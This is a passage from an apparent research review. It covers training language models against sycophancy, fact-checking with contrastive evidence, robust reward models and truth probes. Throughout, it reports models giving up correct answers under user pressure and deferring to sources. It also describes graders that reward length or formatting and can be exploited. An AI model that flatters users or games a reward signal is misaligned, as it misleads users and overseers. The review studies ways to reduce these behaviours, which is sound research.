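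Only a model that judges the claims gets all four rows right. Adding incorrect labels would easily repair the training data, because "is" and "is not" would then both appear in true and false claims.

The opinion questions also can't show whether a model has learned to judge truth, because they have no correct answers. A model can match the user less often by following any rule that ignores the user, even a bad one. The smallest model seems to have done this.

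### The same idea on ordinary questions

A more recent experiment avoids these problems. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used 1,000 true/false questions that don't come from the "is" and "is not" template and cover subjects such as science, health, programming and common myths. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, to answer 800 of them correctly, both with and without a user's opinion, and kept 100 for testing.

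After training, the model changed its answer on only 1% of the test questions when the user's opinion was added, a drop of 23 points. Its accuracy rose by 22 points with the opinion and by one point without it. Always answering "true" or always answering "false" would have scored about 50%. The model also can't have gained much by opposing the user, because it gave nearly the same answers when no opinion was present. The improvement held under a second system prompt, which also asked the model to estimate how many people would answer "true".

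Compared with the false sums, this is better evidence that a model can learn to rely on what it knows and ignore the user's opinion. But the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of pressure.

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained only 32 of the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. This reduced sycophancy by 21 points under the training prompt. Under the other prompt, accuracy fell by 12 points when the user's opinion was included and by 15 when it was not. The model had apparently learned behaviour that depended on the instructions it was trained with.

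Their own method calculates rewards without using the correct answers. The model produces 64 responses to one question, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than the responses predicted. For example, if 60% of the responses say "false" but all of them predicted that 40% would, each "false" answer gets a reward of log(60/40), or about 0.41, and each "true" answer gets a penalty of the same size. A second part of the reward favours accurate predictions.

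With this reward, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But when Mytsyk and colleagues tried the same reward on four other small models, sycophancy on these questions clearly fell in only one. They had to choose that model's checkpoint by hand, because later in training it gave the same answers with and without the opinion for reasons unrelated to honesty.

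### When the user is right

Users in the data from Wei and colleagues are right half the time, so a model loses nothing by ignoring them. Real users are often right more than half the time, and then their opinions are evidence. For a question with two possible answers, suppose the user disagrees with the model and is right with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

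where the odds are those in favour of the model's own answer. A model that is 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1. If the user is right 60% of the time, the model should become 73% sure and keep its answer. If the user is right 95% of the time, its confidence should fall to 17%, and it should switch. Only when p is 0.5 should the opinion make no difference.

The training template is an odd choice for teaching a model that the user's opinion is right only half the time, because every user in it is a professor with a PhD in linguistics and the prompt describes every claim as being about linguistics. A model that learns this lesson too broadly will also ignore experts in their own field.

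Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, call this overcorrection. To measure it, they took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a remark from a user who tentatively suggested the correct answer. They counted how often the model accepted it. The table sets these results beside the models' accuracy when a question contained a user's mistake:

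| Method | Mistral-7B: correct despite the mistake | Mistral-7B: accepts a correct suggestion | Qwen2.5-7B: correct despite the mistake | Qwen2.5-7B: accepts a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.1% | – | 11.5% | – |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training on anti-sycophancy data | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
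| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Beigi and colleagues, who propose a method called SMART, also trained models on anti-sycophancy data, using their own version of Wei and colleagues' approach. After this training, the models were better at resisting mistaken suggestions, but they accepted fewer than half of the correct ones.

Without acceptance-test figures for untrained models, it is hard to tell how much the training reduced willingness to accept suggestions. The nearest comparison is with models told to reason step by step, which accepted far more. A model can also pass the acceptance test by agreeing with everything, because every suggestion in it is correct. SMART's scores are impressive mainly because it did best on both tests for these two models, which a model could not do by simply rejecting or accepting every suggestion.

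The anti-sycophancy data may have been unusually one-sided. Beigi and colleagues describe it as promoting disagreement with incorrect prompts. If the users in the data were always wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever a user suggested.

SMART trains the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. It first searches through many possible chains of reasoning, trying more alternatives at points where the model is uncertain. Each step earns a reward equal to the drop in uncertainty about the answer:

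$$r_t = H(Y \mid \text{reasoning before step } t) - H(Y \mid \text{reasoning including step } t)$$

H is entropy, which is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and about 0.72 bits when one has a probability of 80%. A step that lowers entropy from the first value to the second earns the difference, 0.28, before rescaling. The formula gives the same reward if the model becomes 80% sure of the wrong answer, so a further reward for a correct final answer has to distinguish the two cases. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the chains and their rewards.

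The gains depended partly on how the user phrased the challenge. Beigi and colleagues usually had the user say "I don't think that's right, are you sure". They then tried "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect" on LLaMA2-7B. The SMART model's accuracy fell from 51.6% with the usual wording to 38.9% with the new one. The accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning on the final answer fell further, from 36.6% to 16.7%. The untrained model scored 12.4% with the usual wording. Beigi and colleagues don't report its score with the new wording, so some of these drops may have occurred because the new wording is more persuasive.

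SMART did poorly when Mytsyk and colleagues ran it on their true/false questions. Under the ordinary prompt, an opinion still changed 17.2% of the model's answers, a drop of only 5.8 points, and accuracy under pressure didn't improve. Training on data in the style of Wei and colleagues did best, so the two methods rank in the opposite order from the original SMART study. Mytsyk and colleagues changed several details of SMART, and their synthetic training data closely matched the test questions, which would favour the simpler method. They didn't test whether any of the trained models still accepted a correct suggestion.

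### Pressure and evidence

A tentative suggestion is weak evidence, so a model that rejects it isn't always being unreasonable. It has less excuse for ignoring a passage that contains the answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how models respond to pressure and to evidence separately. They call giving up a correct answer under pressure unsupported yielding, and correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence rational updating:

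$$\text{yielding} = P(\text{wrong after pressure} \mid \text{right before}), \qquad \text{updating} = P(\text{right after evidence} \mid \text{wrong before})$$

In the pressure test, the user says "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and asks "Are you sure?" In the evidence test, the model receives a reference note supporting the correct answer. A variation presents the same note as the user's own view, beginning with "I think".

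Ma and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the note, on average across four datasets. It corrected only 53.9% when the note came from the user. Qwen3-8B gave up far fewer of its correct answers, 17.1%, and corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones.

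They then trained the models on pairs of responses, one to prefer and one to avoid. In the anti-pressure pairs, the preferred response keeps a correct answer when the user pushes back. In the updating pairs, it corrects a wrong answer in response to evidence. Joint training uses both types. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the reference note and the second is for the same note from the user.

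| Test questions | Anti-pressure: yielding | Anti-pressure: updating | Joint: yielding | Joint: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA: facts about people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER: true or false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA: maths word problems | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

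On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure cut yielding by about a third of all cases but also cut updating by about half. On PopQA, the model got better at both resisting pressure and updating. Joint training removed this trade-off on EX-FEVER, but on AQuA it made the model yield more often than before.

Across the four models, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but at least one of the updating scores worsened in nine of those 12. Some of these losses were very small. The 3-point loss on TruthfulQA is about two questions, since the test has 120 questions and the model initially got about half of them wrong. The other four combinations were all Qwen3-8B, which yielded more often after the training. Joint training left a conflict on one dataset each for Llama-3.1 and Gemma, two for Llama-3.2 and three for Qwen3.

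The large loss on EX-FEVER may mean only that training made the model less likely to switch answers, not that it stopped reading evidence. The dataset has only two answers, so a model that starts out wrong becomes right whenever it switches, for any reason. A model that reversed its answer every time a user spoke would score 100% on both yielding and updating. Llama-3.1 was not far from this before training. On a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, it gave up 91.2% of its correct answers under empty pressure and corrected 79.9% of its wrong ones after seeing the note. Both figures would fall if training made it less likely to switch.

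PopQA is a better test of whether a model reads the note, because the model has to write the correct name or place, and switching to just any other answer isn't enough. Llama-3.1's updating did not fall on PopQA, but Gemma-3-4B's fell by 3.4 points with the reference note and by 15.7 points when the note came from the user. Llama-3.1 also showed large losses on AQuA, which has five options, so mechanical switching can explain only part of the conflict. Giving models an irrelevant note would show how often they change a wrong answer without using the evidence. Testing a misleading note would also be useful, because every note in these tests supports the correct answer and a model could score well by trusting all of them.

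The wording of the tests could also matter. Both the pressure message and the user's version of the note begin with "I think", so a model might learn to keep its answer whenever it sees those words. On AQuA, Llama-3.1's updating fell by 53.2 points with the user's version and by only 18.3 with the reference note, which fits this explanation. But the two losses were about equal on EX-FEVER, and on PopQA updating improved slightly more with the user's version, so a phrase learned from the pressure messages can't account for the overall pattern.

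For TruthfulQA, a language model wrote the training notes from the correct answers, while the test notes quoted Wikipedia. Llama-3.1's updating still rose by 11.9 points after joint training, so the model had learned more than the style of generated notes.

The conflict also appeared when Ma and colleagues trained the models on the preferred responses alone instead of on pairs, which is closer to the method of Wei and colleagues. Yielding fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, and updating worsened in nine of those. For Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, yielding fell by 10.5 points and updating by a similar amount, while accuracy without feedback fell by 14 points.

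### Deference to other sources

Models may treat a user's claim much like any other information in the prompt. If so, reducing deference to users will also tend to reduce deference to better sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that a model could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer.

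The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They followed an unnamed third party less often than the user. When the prompt stated a source's past accuracy, the models were more likely to follow the source if the stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

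Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models still followed the user's false claim about as often. Deference on factual questions therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the user will read the reply.

For a broader comparison, they included questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or source support the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. A sycophancy test alone would not measure this second difference, so Opus would look much better.

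The same pattern appeared when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy without training. They used system prompts that warned only about deferring to users. For two open models, they also used steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs. Larger drops in deference to users tended to come with larger drops in deference to reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

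These correlations measure how consistently the two drops occur together, not how much deference to sources is lost. The correlation would be 1 even if deference to sources always fell only a tenth as much as deference to users. Some of the lost deference to sources was harmless or even useful, because the sources supported a wrong answer on half of the questions.

To look for a cause, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose the weights using examples of sycophancy but none involving other sources. Sycophancy fell, including on an unfamiliar dataset and with new phrasings of the user's claim, and the models' general abilities stayed largely intact. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from credible sources, even when the corrections were right.

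The two behaviours overlap only partly. When the researchers chose the 1,000 weights using claims from reliable sources instead, about a third were the same, whereas repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave 70% to 85% of the same weights. A more selective intervention may therefore be possible, and Ma and colleagues made a small start on one. They estimated one steering direction for yielding and another for updating, then removed the part the two shared. On TruthfulQA, the number of settings that improved both updating scores without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

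## Fact-checkers and answer graders trained on contrasting examples

Some models are trained only to classify claims or answers as correct or incorrect. The best evidence that contrasting examples help them comes from a fact-checking dataset in which one passage supports a claim and a nearly identical passage refutes it. Models trained on this dataset also did better on test sets written by other people. Answer graders have improved too, but many of their added training pairs share a form that a grader could recognise without judging correctness.

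### Claims that give away their own verdict

Much research on automatic fact-checking uses FEVER, a dataset of about 185,000 claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. A model reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. This is natural language inference with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, so researchers can run a hypothesis-only check on it.

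In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It classified 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and came within about eight points of a leading system that used the evidence. FEVER's annotators wrote false claims by altering existing ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, claims containing "did not" were labelled "refuted" 83% of the time, and those containing "failed to" 88% of the time.

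To remove this cue from testing, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each original pair, so that all four combinations had a clear verdict:

| | Evidence says he is English | Evidence says he is American |
|---|---|---|
| "Tim Roth is an English actor" | Supported | Refuted |
| "Tim Roth is an American actor" | Refuted | Supported |

The symmetric test set contains 956 pairs, built from 239 original pairs. Every phrase in the claims appears equally often with each label, so a model that reads only the claim scores exactly 50%. Three systems trained on FEVER scored between 81% and 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims, but between 56% and 59% on the newly written pairs.

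The symmetric set doesn't remove every cue. A model can get all four Tim Roth items right by checking whether the same nationality appears in the claim and the evidence, which is a form of word matching.

In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) took a BERT model already trained on FEVER and trained it further on about 700 symmetric pairs. Its accuracy on other symmetric pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. One likely reason for the drop is that none of the added pairs has the label "not enough information", so the model could learn to stop using that label.

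Mixing the 700 pairs into FEVER from the start avoided this loss but raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs only to 79.2%. Penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for FEVER gave a better compromise, with 85.1% on the symmetric pairs and 82.2% on FEVER. The same authors constructed the training and test pairs in the same way, so these gains don't show how well the model would handle other kinds of evidence.

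### One claim, two passages

In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built a much larger set of contrasting evidence from edits to Wikipedia. For example, one editor updated the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim that there have been more than 400 cases, and the new one supports it. A model has to compare the numbers, because "400" appears in neither sentence.

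To build the VitaminC dataset, annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. Where possible, they wrote two claims for each of these edits, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. They made another 163,180 pairs from FEVER claims by rewriting the evidence to reverse the verdict.

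The table shows results for ALBERT-xlarge, a relative of BERT. Teams competing to break FEVER-trained models wrote the adversarial claims. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims for which the model changed its verdict when given contrasting evidence.

| Training data | VitaminC, real edits | FEVER | Adversarial claims | Symmetric set | ANLI | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
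| FEVER | 58.6% | 96.5% | 72.6% | 87.1% | 36.0% | 64.6% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 61.2% | 96.8% | 70.0% | 89.8% | 37.7% | 70.4% |
| VitaminC | 88.6% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 94.8% | 42.7% | 89.6% |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 88.9% | 96.1% | 80.9% | 94.8% | 40.3% | 90.9% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. Adding MNLI to FEVER lowered accuracy on the adversarial claims. When Schuster and colleagues held the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced more and more of the FEVER examples with VitaminC ones, accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric sets kept rising.

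Annotators wrote the FEVER-based part of VitaminC by the same procedure as the symmetric set, so a model could do well on that set by learning patterns the procedure produces. The same may be true of the verdict changes, since they also involve FEVER claims with contrasting evidence. The adversarial claims and ANLI are better evidence because different people wrote them. VitaminC training raised accuracy by ten points on the adversarial claims and nearly seven on ANLI, although 42.7% on ANLI is still not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

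ALBERT's transfer to MNLI is more striking. It scored 79% after training only on VitaminC, compared with 38% after training only on FEVER and 89% after training on MNLI itself. It can't have reached 79% by learning cues in VitaminC's claims, because they contain hardly any. A classifier given the claims based on real edits, without the evidence, scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported".

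Word overlap could still explain part of the transfer. The researchers asked annotators not to copy phrases from the evidence, but overlap remained slightly higher for supported claims than for refuted ones. Even so, the training and test data differ in their authors, sources and purpose, and few experiments with counterfactual pairs for inference have shown such a large gain across such differences.

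### Removing the evidence

Large language models pose a different problem for fact-checking because they can often give the right verdict from facts memorized in training, then cite a passage they didn't need. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this by deleting the sentences a model had cited and asking it again. A model that relies on the evidence should then answer "not enough information".

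They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to behave this way, with a method called REAL. Each FEVER claim appears twice in the training data. One copy comes with the full document, and the model is trained to give the correct verdict and the sentences that justify it. The other comes with the same document minus those sentences, and the model is trained to answer "not enough information". Three other language models first looked for supporting sentences that FEVER's annotators had missed, since leaving one in the document would make the "not enough information" label wrong.

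| Training | FEVER accuracy | Share of it lost without the cited evidence | Climate-FEVER accuracy | Share of it lost without the cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for fact-checking | 83.1% | 43.8% | 69.4% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 84.5% | 3.9% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% | 74.9% | 95.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate and much less sensitive to the loss of its evidence. But Deng and colleagues left out all claims originally labelled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning gave the model no examples of that label. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from REAL teaching the model to use the label at all.

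The new behaviour carried over from FEVER to other subjects. On scientific claims and claims about COVID-19, the REAL model lost over 92% of its accuracy when the cited evidence was removed. With the evidence present, its accuracy was within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning on those claims, but almost ten points lower on Climate-FEVER, which covers climate change. Every claim in these tests is labelled "supported" or "refuted", so a model that has become too ready to answer "not enough information" will lose points.

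The added examples all have the same label, and none contains a sentence that closely matches the claim. A model could detect this pattern and learn to answer "not enough information" when there is no matching sentence, and otherwise decide from memory or from the wording of the claim. It would pass the deletion test without checking what the matching sentence says. Reversing the evidence, as VitaminC does, would expose this rule, and so would using a related passage that doesn't settle the claim.

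Researchers disagree about how to score a model when the evidence has been altered. Under VitaminC, an answer that follows the passage is correct even if the passage is fictional. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, count that answer as a mistake if the model had the right one before it saw the evidence. They subtracted the rate at which false evidence misled a model from the rate at which accurate evidence corrected it. The difference was +0.235 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.661 for Llama3-8B, so Llama was misled at a much higher rate than it was corrected.

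A model trained to follow its evidence perfectly would do badly on this second test because it would accept every false passage. VitaminC and REAL train a model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. This is useful when the passages are reliable, but it doesn't teach the model to judge whether a passage is true.

### Training a grader on better, worse and equal answers

A reward model scores another language model's answers during training, so that the second model learns to produce high-scoring answers. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. If r is the score, the standard loss for a pair is −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. People often prefer longer or more neatly formatted answers, so the reward model may learn to reward length and formatting.

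*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduced a method called Crome to prevent this:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities. The rewritten answer and the original form a pair, and the label says which is better.
3. To make ties, the method takes two answers to the same question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither is now a useful answer, so the grader should score them equally.
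4. A grader trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the method keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about. This is the reverse of the filter that Zhang and colleagues used for inference data.
5. A new grader trains on the original pairs and the remaining new ones.

For the ties, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. Writing Δ for the difference between two scores, the full loss is

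$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

with λ set to 1. A tie costs 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in front of the tie term, which would reward unequal scores, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

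Nobody has to name the irrelevant features. Suppose Gemini makes an answer clearer but also longer. Training on that preference pair can teach the grader to reward length as well as clarity. If the same two answers also appear as a tie under another question, the tie teaches the grader not to reward the extra length there.

The table gives results for graders that are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers side by side. Their training data comes from UltraFeedback. RewardBench is a standard test for graders, and ReWordBench changes its items in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

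| Grader | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome gained most on the reworded test, although its training pairs did not deliberately include those changes. It did slightly worse on data like its own training data, where surface cues still help. The gains depended on the model that wrote the new answers. Crome scored 67.9% on reWordBench when the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead of Gemini, and its lead over RRM fell from eight points to about three.

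On RewardBench's hard chat questions, Crome beat RRM in only three of six comparisons across different models and types of grader. It beat RRM more consistently on safety and reasoning.

### What the added pairs have in common

In Crome's preference pairs, a rewritten answer is preferred if Gemini improved it and rejected if Gemini made it worse. As long as both kinds are common, recognising Gemini's style alone does little to help a grader pick the better answer. The grader could still learn what Gemini's deliberate faults look like, and these may differ from models' accidental mistakes.

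The ties are easier to recognise, because neither answer has anything to do with the question. A grader could fit all of them by learning to give irrelevant answers equal scores, and still reward length whenever an answer is on topic. The gains on reWordBench suggest that the grader learned more than that, but another version of Crome did even better there. In that version, Gemini rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one but keeps the worse answer's style, and the two count as a tie. Both answers are on topic, so a grader can't recognise these ties by their irrelevance. However, Gemini may not match the content exactly, which would make some of the labels wrong.

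A form shared by training examples with the same label does less harm when it is a good reason for that label. Researchers found in 2025 that a grader trained on contentless answers marked wrong also rejected contentless answers it had not seen. Rejecting them is sound because an answer with no content is never correct. But a grader can learn to do this without getting any better at telling a correct solution from a plausible wrong one.

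Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out what a single tie can teach. They studied a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate grader, but their loss for ties has the same form as Crome's. In a log-linear model, where a weighted sum of features determines the score, the gradient on the weights of the irrelevant features is

$$g = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

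where m is the current difference between the two scores, d is the difference between the answers' irrelevant features, and β is a constant. If the model already scores the answers equally, m is zero and the tie has no effect. A tie with a score difference of 2 has about 7.6 times the effect of one with the same d and a difference of 0.2.

The gradient also points only along d, so a pair of answers that differ in length but not in flattery does not directly change the weight for flattery. Crome can therefore handle irrelevant features that nobody listed, but only if they differ between the answers in some of its tied pairs. The answers come from real preference data, so common features such as length and formatting will vary a lot. Rare features may not, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* leaves open how well the method would handle a completely new one.

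Another way to avoid the problem is to keep rewritten answers out of the training examples, so the grader can't learn to treat rewriting as a sign of the label. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewritten answers only to decide how much weight each training pair gets. It applies simple rules to change the formatting, length or tone of the preferred answer, measures how much the grader's preference shifts, and gives the pair less weight if the shift is large.

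Liu and colleagues' weighting method raised the accuracy of a grader based on Qwen3-4B from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features tend to favour the worse answer. Guessing between two answers would also get 50%, so the method made the grader rely less on misleading surface features but did not make it a good judge of these items. An 8-billion-parameter version rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The weights had to be updated as the grader changed. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5%.

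### Separating features inside the grader

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the grader's structure rather than adding examples. Its method, CausalRM, splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second small network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation so that this network fails. Together, the two parts must contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation. A penalty limits how much information the scoring part can hold. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) also scores answers from internal features meant to be free of bias.

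The aim resembles counterfactual invariance, but preference labels don't identify which features are irrelevant. If people chose the longer answer in most training pairs, length helps to predict their choices. The preference loss then favours keeping length in the scoring part, and the second network's task favours removing it from the other part. Only the limit on information discourages this, and it also restricts useful features. Crome at least uses a language model's list of relevant qualities as some outside guidance.

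CausalRM did better in practice than this objection might suggest. In one test, Yang and colleagues added a fixed opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then to 30% of both kinds of answer in the test data. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered an ordinary grader's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. If they added the phrase to each test answer independently, a grader that always preferred answers with the phrase would lose about nine points, so the ordinary grader seems to have relied on it heavily.

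They describe this as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't agree with anyone's opinion, and it was identical in training and testing. The result shows that CausalRM can resist a strong cue that appears in its training data, but not whether it would resist flattery in varied wording.

The results on mathematics are more informative, because the researchers used the graders to train language models and then checked the models' final answers against known solutions. A grader that rewards the wrong style can't inflate that score. Models trained with CausalRM got 74.0% right on two familiar datasets and 89.6% on five others, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for models trained with an ordinary grader. The best competing method achieved most of the same gain, reaching 72.5% and 88.5%.

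## What measurements inside models show about truth and wording

Most of the tests so far judge a model by its answers. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and check whether true statements produce different activations from false ones. If they do regardless of wording, counterexamples may only need to teach the model to use a distinction it already makes, as in the missed connection hypothesis for BERT.

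The activations of more capable models separate true from false statements about simple facts, even when the statements contain the word "not". The evidence that this holds for unusual wording is weaker. A model's answers also may not depend on this distinction, even if researchers can find it in the activations.

### How to train a truth probe

A truth probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, not the text. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect statements with known truth values, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the end of the statement, because information in these models flows only forwards and the activations at earlier words can't reflect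 the whole sentence. They then train the probe to output values close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and test it on statements that weren't used in training.

Most probes are linear. If h is a statement's activation vector minus the average over the training statements, the probe computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

where σ again turns a score into a probability. Training finds w, which researchers call the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also use a simpler recipe, in which w is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

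Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way that training a model to predict the next word can produce an internal direction separating true statements from false ones. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Telling the two apart therefore helps the model predict what comes next. The model memorised individual facts first and learned to separate true from false much later.

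A control shows that the probe doesn't create the separation by itself. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and on a copy with random weights. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. AUC was 1.0 for the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 for the random copy. But a probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can learn a shortcut just as the inference models did.

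### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found such a shortcut. They trained probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using Azaria and Mitchell's method, and tested them on topics left out of training. The probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts and 72–77% of statements about companies. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41% for facts and 43–56% for companies.

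They then trained the probes on data much like counterexample data. To prepare a probe for negated facts, they added the same facts without negation and 550 negated statements about companies to its training data. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. In the reverse experiment, accuracy on negated company statements was between 57% and 63%.

Marks and Tegmark had more success with simpler statements and the LLaMA-2 models. Their templates include "The city of [city] is in [country]", translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. Adding negated city statements to the plain ones made probes more accurate on other datasets, mostly because they did better on negated translations. The probes may have learned only to handle "not" better, but adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped on datasets with quite different sentences. With the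 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on these comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures by dividing the truth signal in two. One part points the same way for plain and negated statements, and the other reverses when a statement contains "not". Their classifier, which takes account of both, reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. In simplified form, with t as +1 for true and −1 for false, and s as +1 for plain and −1 for negated, a statement's centred activation is

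$$h \approx t\,g + t\,s\,q$$

where g is the general direction and q the one that reverses. For city statements, the product ts is +1 whenever the city and country belong together, so q may simply represent that association. "Paris" goes with "France" in "Paris is not in France" too.

A probe that subtracts averages and sees only plain statements learns w = 2(g + q). For negated statements, the average gap between true and false activations is 2(g − q), so the gap between their scores is

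$$2(g+q)\cdot 2(g-q) = 4\left(\|g\|^2 - \|q\|^2\right)$$

If q is longer than g, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements in training, q cancels and w becomes 2g, much as a surface cue cancels in Joshi and He's linear model.

Which part is longer depends on the layer. For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on new plain ones. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUC near zero, but probes from the middle layers did better. The strengths of the two directions changed in the order the formula predicts. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the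 truth-related variation and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

The model matters too. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
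| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
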